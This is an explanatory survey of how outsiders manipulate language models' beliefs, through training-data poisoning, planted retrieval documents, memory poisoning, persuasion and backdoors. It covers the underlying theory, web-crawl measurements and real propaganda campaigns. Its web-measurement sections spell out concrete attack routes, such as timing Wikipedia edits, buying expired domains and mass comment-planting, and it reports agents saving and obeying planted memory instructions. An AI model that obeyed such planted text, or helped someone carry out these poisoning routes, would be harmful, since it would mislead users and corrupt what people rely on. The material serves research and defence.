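# Adversarial manipulation of what AI systems believe: data poisoning, planted disinformation and persuasion attacks

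## What a model's belief is and how outsiders can reach it

Adversarial manipulation of an AI system's beliefs means planting text to make the system present false answers as true. The people who attempt it range from propagandists to companies promoting their own products. They rarely need to break into anything, because chatbots depend on text that strangers write.

### How text becomes an answer

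A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Most of that text comes from the web, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts the amount at trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people prefer. Some developers later train a finished model on newer text, which is called continual pretraining.

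Models receive more text after training. With retrieval, software looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. This changes the model's input but not its parameters. Memory works similarly over weeks or months. The assistant saves notes, and the software adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes these notes as covering personal preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions.

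### Belief as a preference between two answers

"Belief" here means a measurable preference for one answer over a competing one, and implies nothing about consciousness. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, take a question x, its true answer y⁺ and a plausible false answer y⁻, and define the strength of the belief as the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

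Above zero, the model favours the true answer; below zero, the false one.

One of their test items asks for the capital of France and compares "Paris" with "Marseille". Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "Marseille" 0.02, and all other outputs 0.38. Then Δ = ln 0.60 − ln 0.02 = ln 30, or about +3.4. If training on false text changed the probabilities to 0.10 for "Paris" and 0.50 for "Marseille", Δ would be ln 0.2, or about −1.6.

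Unlike a count of right answers, Δ shows when a belief weakens. A model that has slid from +3.4 to +0.5 may still answer "Paris" every time. But Δ depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers that a researcher picked in advance. A model that gives "Lyon" 0.90, "Paris" 0.06 and "Marseille" 0.002 also scores +3.4, even though its most likely answer is wrong.

False text can push the value below zero. Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on passages about 52 well-established facts, and varied the share of passages that gave the false answer. The models gave the false answer in 5–9% of responses when a tenth of the passages were false, and in more than 55% when nine tenths or more were. When every passage was false, the average difference at the network's last layer fell to about −7.3, or odds of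 roughly 1,500 to one in favour of the falsehood. These shares of false passages are high because the training text contained only statements about the chosen facts, so they are a poor guide to how much false text would matter in an ordinary training set.

*Are language models rational?* (2024), a paper on whether norms of coherence apply to these systems, uses a different measure of belief: the probability that the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The paper adds the condition that it makes sense to talk about a model having beliefs at all. If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.02, the result is 0.97. This is Δ on another scale, since the ratio equals 1/(1 + e^−Δ) when the two answers are "yes" and "no".

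A more distant alternative is to look inside the network. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small classifier to sort statements as true, false or neither, based on the model's internal activity. Any statement classified as true counts as a belief, even if it is in fact false. This method could detect when a model's internal state differs from its written answer, but its results are only as reliable as the classifier.

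*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges that it is still disputed whether any of this should be called "belief". To address this, it checks whether a model answers related questions consistently, and larger models passed these checks more often. A preference on a single question is weaker evidence and does not show whether the model also relies on the claim when it reasons about something else.

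### Four routes

**Training data.** Almost anyone can write text that ends up in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues give Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts as examples. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with only an ordinary web user's access, who leaves comments on other people's pages. That attacker cannot choose which pages a developer will collect and has to wait for the next round of training.

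Text that does get through can affect every user for as long as the model stays in service, and removing its influence may require retraining from scratch. Post-training sometimes removes part of that influence. At the highest dose Graf and colleagues tried, their smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the planted preference after instruction tuning, while the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion) kept less than 15%. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the trend is suggestive at best. Users can't see the training data. Developers can, but their filters mostly judge whole documents, so a false comment under a respectable article tends to pass with it.

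**Retrieved documents.** Anyone who can publish a page that an assistant's search tool will find, or add a file to the collection that a company's assistant searches, can attack through retrieval without waiting for a new model. *ER-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on memory, cites earlier experiments in which planted documents reliably corrupted answers to chosen questions without any retraining. The effect lasts while the document remains available and ranks highly enough to be retrieved. Once it disappears, the same model answers from other material. A user can notice the planted document if the assistant lists its sources and the user opens them. Some campaigns publish in bulk so that language models will absorb the material in training or retrieve and cite it, a practice known as LLM grooming.

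**Stored memory.** Here the attacker needs the assistant to save a single bad note. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assume an outsider who cannot touch the memory directly and can only place text in a web page, document or email that an agent will process. They identify four ways in which that text can end up in long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit request to save something.
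- It follows a standing rule to keep whatever looks relevant.
- It condenses a long session into a summary, planted text included.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

The attacks succeeded 50% of the time on average against two agent systems. The agent that read and wrote memory more freely was easier to poison.

A saved note persists after the conversation that produced it, and current systems keep no reliable record of where it came from. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted invented facts about the user that had no effect until a later conversation triggered their retrieval. Up to 99.8% of the attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a stored memory, as did 95% on Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model. When the software later retrieved one, the model took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations.

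The harm stays within one user's account. That user is best placed to find it, since most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, but few seem to look. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember the company favourably. These were attempts, and Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

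**Conversation.** In a persuasion attack, a user argues with a model to try to make it give up a correct answer. Anyone who can type to the model can do this. The attack does not change the model's parameters, and its effect normally ends with the session. The user sees the whole exchange, so little is hidden, and the person misled is mostly the user.

However, a conclusion reached in one conversation can affect later ones. An assistant with memory may save it. Developers may also train on users' ratings of answers, so a private conversation can change the model that everyone uses. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how an attacker who can only submit prompts and rate answers can exploit this. A few hundred rated examples measurably affected the model after training, even when mixed with honest feedback, and the effects carried over to contexts unlike those in which the attacker had given the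 ratings.

### False beliefs, backdoors and injected instructions

Not every successful attack along these routes changes a belief. Zhang and colleagues tested the two main kinds of training attack. In one, which they call belief manipulation, they planted dialogues that consistently favoured one product over another, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison. When asked in plain words after post-training whether Texas is larger than California, one of their models answered that Texas is slightly smaller. The attack required no special input, so any user who asked could get the false answer.

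Their other attacks installed backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish. Without the trigger, the model's output was indistinguishable from a clean model's on the measure they used, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. A backdoor could also plant a false claim. Δ would then stay positive on every normal question and turn negative only when the trigger was present.

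An injected instruction targets an agent's behaviour. *MIND* (2026), a proposed defence for agent memory, gives the example of an agent asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The attacker has planted a memory record with an instruction to output the opposite of whatever answer the agent retrieves, so it replies "No". The attack depends on the agent having the correct answer to invert.

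The log-probability measure Δ cannot distinguish these cases unless the researcher controls the input, because it depends on everything the model is given. A planted command can make Δ negative just as a false document can. If the researcher removes the planted text and measures again, the result shows whether training left the model with a false preference. Someone has to read the removed text to judge whether it worked as evidence or as an order, because the second measurement does not show this.

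The difference matters for defence because many filters against prompt injection (the smuggling of instructions into a model's input) look for commands. Dash and colleagues found that these filters miss fabricated facts written as ordinary information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, also lists targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and indirect prompt injection separately. Real cases can fit both classes. The prompts that Microsoft collected are written as instructions, but a stored note that a certain firm is a trusted source will then act much like a belief about that firm.

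### From spam filters to language models

Attacks on learning systems are older than chatbots. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past a filter. They credit a 2006 paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues with sorting attacks into those made during training and those made on a finished system. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked the training of SpamBayes, a popular free filter. They sent it messages full of everyday words, which it learned to associate with spam, and it began discarding legitimate mail. With 101 such messages, about 1% of the training set, the filter was useless. That share understates the amount of text involved, since at 2% of the mail the attack messages contained more than six times as many tokens as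 the original data. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its exchanges on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day after users got it to post racist abuse. Language models trained on the open web then gave strangers far more opportunity to tamper with training data. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch to test whether poison planted in pretraining survives post-training, and at 0.1% of the data, three of their four attacks left a measurable effect.

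The evidence since then includes mathematical theory, measurements of the web, controlled experiments on training, retrieval and conversation, audits of public chatbots, reports of real campaigns and tests of defences. The results conflict. Laboratory attacks often succeed with little material, but audits differ widely on how often public chatbots repeat a planted claim, from almost never to in most answers.

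## Theory: how much false data a learner can withstand

Leslie Valiant proposed a formal model of learning from examples in 1984 and extended it to include errors in 1985. In the extended model, each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary instead of an honest source. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct answers, how often each honest example occurs, and the learner's internal state. The learner must still find a rule whose error rate on honest examples is below some target ε.

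### Two truths that produce the same data

In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any learning problem this is impossible once the corrupted share β reaches a certain limit:

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Neither more data nor more computing power raises it.

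The proof describes two possible worlds and an adversary who makes both produce the same data. For example, a learner might receive statements labelled true in worlds that differ only in whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. One honest statement in ten is about the bridge. In the first world, a typical batch of 110 statements has 100 honest ones, ten of which give 1931, and the adversary adds ten that give 1932. In the second world, the honest ten give 1932 and the adversary's ten give 1931. Either way, the learner gets 90 statements about other things, ten for 1931 and ten for 1932. (Statements labelled false work the same way in reverse.) The learner can only guess the year, and if it guesses wrong, its error rate is 10%. The adversary wrote 10 of the 110 statements, which is where the 9.1% comes from.

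So the adversary only has to match the amount of honest text on the disputed point. If one honest statement in a million mentions the bridge, about one planted statement in a million is enough to hide the date. This is a reason to expect learners to be vulnerable in data voids, which are topics with little reliable material.

Learners can tolerate far more random error than deliberate corruption. When labels flip at random, learners for some non-trivial problems can tolerate error rates approaching 50%, because random mistakes don't all favour the same wrong answer. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can withstand an adversary by choosing the rule that disagrees least with a large sample, but their guarantee holds only when the corrupted share is below ε/4, and finding that rule may take impractically long. The learner also needs far more data near the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near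 the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum number of examples that includes a term of order ε/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the corrupted share and the limit. Shrinking the gap tenfold makes that term a hundred times larger.

Valiant's adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples. A propagandist who edits chosen Wikipedia pages is more like the "nasty" adversary, who picks which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the two adversaries in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* and find that the results differ greatly depending on whether the learner must handle any distribution of examples or one fixed distribution.

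These results are about classifying statements, and producing text can be easier. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) considers a learner that reads an endless stream of strings and has to produce new valid ones. The learner can succeed even if invalid strings never stop arriving, as long as they are infrequent enough. But it can avoid doubtful strings, while a chatbot asked about the bridge has to give a year or admit that it doesn't know.

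### Copies and independent reports

The adversary's ten statements about the bridge could all be copies of one text. If so, the learner should count them as one report, because under Bayes' rule it multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the strength of each independent report.

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten copies of one report provide only as much evidence as one, so the odds rise only to 2 to 1,000. A learner that treats the copies as independent overstates the odds by a factor of 512.

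Websites often copy each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across several sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how copying can defeat a majority vote. In its example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one source gets all five right. Another is often wrong, and two more have copied from it. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Giving more weight to sources that usually agree with the majority makes the result worse, because the copied source and one of its copiers then look the most accurate.

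Their remedy is to look for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth, but there are many ways to be wrong, so they will rarely make the same error independently. Say each source is wrong with probability e, each question has n possible false answers, and a copier copies a given answer with probability c. Two independent sources give the same false answer with probability e²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is

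$$ec + (1-c)\frac{e^2}{n}$$

With e = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, these come to 0.004 and about 0.161. A shared error is therefore about 40 times as likely if one source copies from the other as if the two are independent, while a shared true answer is only 1.2 times as likely. The method then reduces a copier's vote to 1 − c, the chance that it found the answer itself. An original and two copies count as 1.4 votes instead of 3, so two independent sources outvote them.

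The method detects copiers by the false answers they share, but working out which answers are false depends on knowing which sources are copiers, so it alternates between the two until the results settle. It also assumes that independent sources are more likely to give the truth than any particular falsehood. It would find little evidence of copying in a planted network of sites that copied accurate news and shared only one lie.

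What a learner should conclude therefore depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from, who made it and whether it was changed. The same ten documents can justify even odds or odds of 1 to 500, depending on who copied whom. In the bridge example, provenance could distinguish the two worlds by showing which ten statements shared an author. Ordinary pretraining does not correct for copying, because it trains the model to predict each passage, copies included. Developers remove many duplicates, but reworded copies are harder to catch.

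### A defence with a guarantee

Some defences limit an attacker's influence without identifying the planted text. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding a document cannot change which parts the others are in. The k models then vote on each answer.

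One planted document enters one part and can change at most one vote. Suppose 101 models vote 71 to 30 for the true answer. In the worst case, each poisoned document moves one vote from the true answer to the false one, narrowing the lead by two. Twenty documents leave the vote at 51 to 50, so changing the result would take at least twenty-one. In general, the number of documents that a two-way vote can withstand is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. An altered document counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the same vote is safe against ten alterations.

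The guarantee still applies if the poison is already in the data. If 20 or fewer of the documents are planted, removing them would not change the answer. But this guarantees only that the answer matches the one the clean data would have produced, which may itself be wrong.

The cost is that each of the 101 models trains on about 1% of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10):

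| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions that half the test images provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 45% | none |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so thousands of small models still mostly agree. Photographs are harder to learn, so models trained on too few of them make more mistakes and their votes split. The guarantee then shrinks even though more models are voting.

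The same problem would affect facts that few documents mention. If only 30 documents give a bridge's opening date, at most 30 of the 101 models will have been trained on it. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. That leaves some room for improvement. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from far fewer parts by using information about the individual models as well as their votes, but it covers only changed labels and requires sufficiently wide networks.

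Language models add a further difficulty because they write one token at a time, and a change to an early token affects everything after it. A guarantee that no token will change is also stricter than most users need, since a reworded answer can be just as good. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful phrase. They certified an agent's tool calls against an attacker changing up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, splitting and voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The experiments dealt with post-training data, and every answer required running many models, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as a substantial burden. Other defences avoid retraining by taking a similar vote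 over retrieved passages.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that partition aggregation also protects against backdoors, provided the attacker can install them only by poisoning training data. An attacker who trains the model has much more power. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to build a program for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

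The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model treats part of its input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.

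A second type of backdoor remains undetected even when someone fully inspects the model and its training data. The attacker runs the standard training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for two kinds of classifier, both much simpler than a modern language model.

All of these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI systems have recently made progress on some related problems. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were not among them. The backdoor relies on digital signatures but works with any secure signature scheme, so an attacker could switch to one that is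 still secure.

One of the inspection-proof backdoors relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. In November an Anthropic model found a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack exploits algebraic structure that some systems add for efficiency. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on lattices without that structure, and some new evidence that they are secure. The backdoor uses lattices without the structure, so the problems it relies on still appear to be hard, although the panel did not discuss backdoors. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves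 a related problem, but its algorithm needs more samples than the known ways of converting the standard lattice problem into that one can supply, so it is not an attack on the standard problem.

The other inspection-proof backdoor depends on the planted clique problem, which is the task of finding a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to one another in a large random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no efficient method is known when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes in the network.

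People who can only plant text probably cannot build such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoned data would leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule for recognising it. If that rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor. Tests on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. However, the defender still has to collect examples of the trigger, which can be difficult if the attacker seldom uses it.

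### From worst cases to particular lies

None of these theorems predicts whether a model will learn a particular lie. The malicious-error bound describes the best possible learner against the best possible adversary, and it concerns average error over all examples. A model with an error rate of 0.1% meets a strict accuracy target even if the attacker's chosen lie is among its mistakes.

The models that Churina and colleagues trained repeated some falsehoods even when true passages outnumbered false ones nine to one, far from the even split at which the truth becomes impossible to identify. The bound does not explain this result because it leaves out how plausible a lie is, how it is worded, what the model learned earlier and when in training the lie appears. It also expresses the danger as a share of the data, whereas some training experiments have found that a fixed number of documents can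 be enough to poison a model even as the dataset grows.

Partition aggregation does give a guarantee in terms of the number of poisoned documents, but only for systems built from separate models that vote. It does not show that a single model trained on all the data would be safe with 20 poisoned documents or would fail with 21.

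## Measurements of the web: how planted text gets into training data

Proofs about poisoning assume an adversary already controls part of the data. Researchers have measured the web to find out whether an outsider can gain that control. Most of them use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and lets anyone download the results. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers filter these crawls into training sets, and Common Crawl lists Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among them. Much of each crawl is unusable. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), only 58% of captured pages yield at least 500 characters of clean text.

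### Expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether an outsider could poison ten public image collections. Each collection is a list of web addresses with a caption or a name for each image. The lists omit the images themselves for reasons of cost, copyright and privacy, so anyone who wants to train on a collection has to download them from those addresses, often years after the curators compiled the list.

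By then, some owners have stopped paying for their domain names. A new owner can put any image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the new image with the old caption. Older collections are more exposed. In a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of about 400 million captioned images. Not all of these domains were for sale at a low price, but at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten collections, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. In a simulated attack on their own copy, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images, and the resulting model mislabelled the target picture 60% of the time.

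They also bought six expired domains from each collection to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They checked two of the collections for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

Several maintainers then changed how they publish their data, and six datasets now include a hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download program. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes a revised collection of 5.5 billion images that also lists a hash with each address. Websites often resize or re-encode their images for innocent reasons, and the check rejects those files too. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched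 the original files. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Three large datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues also studied how false text could get into training data through Wikipedia. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site, so it regularly publishes a copy of every article. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false sentence that is online when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. The program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to appear just before an article was copied. Using 18 months of editing records, the researchers estimated that such an attacker could get false text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles.

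They made no edits, and they thought poisoning on that scale unlikely because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. But someone planting a single lie would not need that scale, and would have roughly a 6.5% chance of getting one well-timed edit into the copy.

Most other languages were more exposed, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Training sets in these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the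 share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Delay doesn't help against edits that nobody reverts. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a report from the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab, counted 1,907 Wikipedia links to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The links were on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Training on these pages doesn't include the linked articles, but the sentences that cite them may repeat their claims.

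### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, where there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no community of editors to correct it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on a stranger's web page would end up in training data. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

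$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. 71.9% of the planted comments remained after they ran a program that developers use to strip out menus and other clutter.

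For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the English pages passed a quality filter. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps.

Text planted on a page has an overall chance of about 0.13% of getting into the training set, so an attacker has to try about 770 pages for each document that gets in. In training experiments, 250 documents can be enough to install a backdoor, which would require roughly 190,000 attempts. An attacker could plausibly make that many with automated commenting.

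Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to get only about 6,300 comments published. But in Graf and colleagues' count of comment systems, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the overall chance of success would fall to about 0.03%, and planting 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. Spam filters and moderators, which the simulation left out, would raise the number further. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, and its crawler may not return after the comment appears.

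Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison counts documents, and most encyclopedia articles are much longer than 37 words, so the planted comments would make up a far smaller share of the text than Wikipedia does.

The filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed, but the revised comments did not pass significantly more often. The wording makes little difference because the filters score whole pages, and even a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed.

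### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisers also put text on pages they don't own, so Graf and colleagues checked whether advertisements end up in Common Crawl. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A script normally fills each slot when a visitor opens the page, but Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without running scripts.

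A crawler that runs scripts would not collect advertisers' text either. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, 76% of the ad slots contained a separate frame, whose contents browsers keep apart from the text of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic links and stray bits of code, and none of it came from advertisers. These results cover only advertisements that outside networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers approve and which often appear as ordinary text.

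Some developers add a further step in which a language model rewrites web pages as cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked what was left:

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
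| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger in front of a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| False or one-sided claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing a passage changes its wording but keeps its meaning. A backdoor trigger is usually an odd string of characters with no meaning to preserve, so a rewriter will drop it. A claim that one aircraft maker is better than another usually survives, often in better English. Rewriting therefore protects against many backdoors but much less against false beliefs. If a developer paraphrased its training data, getting 250 false claims into it would take about 290,000 attempts instead of 190,000. The test used one model, which was not told to check facts.

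### Propaganda in the archive

Carlini et al. and Graf et al. estimated what an attacker could do, while DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) looked for the output of real campaigns in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to copy because it provides crawlers with a directory of its pages. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would have been only about 20 pages per million. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the audit did not measure this effect.

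Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, left much less text in Common Crawl. The archive includes many of the network's sites, but the pages load their articles through scripts, as most advertising slots do. DFRLab checked several and found no article text. The firms' paid press releases are ordinary text and did get into the archive.

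Counting pages by domain can miss most copies of a text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched by wording. They collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the government had scripted or had distributed through an official app, and looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news domains, so a search limited to those domains would have missed the rest. DFRLab's count of Pravda pages likewise leaves out any copies on other sites.

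Counting documents by domain can also greatly overstate how much propaganda a crawl contains. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network and found nearly two million documents for 2024 alone. He estimated that only 2.68% of all the documents he matched were hardcore propaganda. Some matches dated from 2013, a decade before the English-language Pravda site began to grow. *Pravda* means "truth" and is a common newspaper title in Slavic countries, so his list probably included unrelated newspapers.

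### Honest sources are leaving

In theory, a liar only has to match the amount of honest text on the disputed point, so fewer lies are needed when there is less honest text. Many reputable publishers now withhold their text from AI crawlers using robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among news sites with such a file, 60% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that this difference may tilt training sets towards low-quality or polarised content.

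Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb datasets for news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They divided these into editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, and controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Among English pages from the two groups, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise since 2024 came mostly from independent outlets opting out of crawling, as the number of controlled pages changed much less. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

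State media of both kinds are still a small part of the English data, at 0.2–0.6% of pages in each crawl. They make up much more of the data in some other languages, including 7.8% of pages in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. Controlled outlets supply more than half of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all the Uyghur text in the dataset. Much of this material may be accurate, and Li and colleagues do not judge whether it is true. Publishing it is also not an attack on language models. But if a government wanted to plant a false claim in Uyghur, there would be little other text to compete with it.

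The FineWeb figures cover filtered text, so they are closer than raw crawl counts to what a model learns from. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% also accounts for filtering, but only with Dolma 3's filters. Companies that build the leading chatbots may crawl different pages, revisit them at different rates, and filter more strictly. DFRLab expects the risk to be greatest for smaller developers, who depend more on public crawls and tend to filter them less.

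### Looking for traces in finished models

When a company doesn't publish its training data, researchers can look for signs of a text in the model itself. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without post-training, by giving it the opening of a January 2023 article in which RT promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, which probably helped the model memorise it. DFRLab could not run the same test on the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

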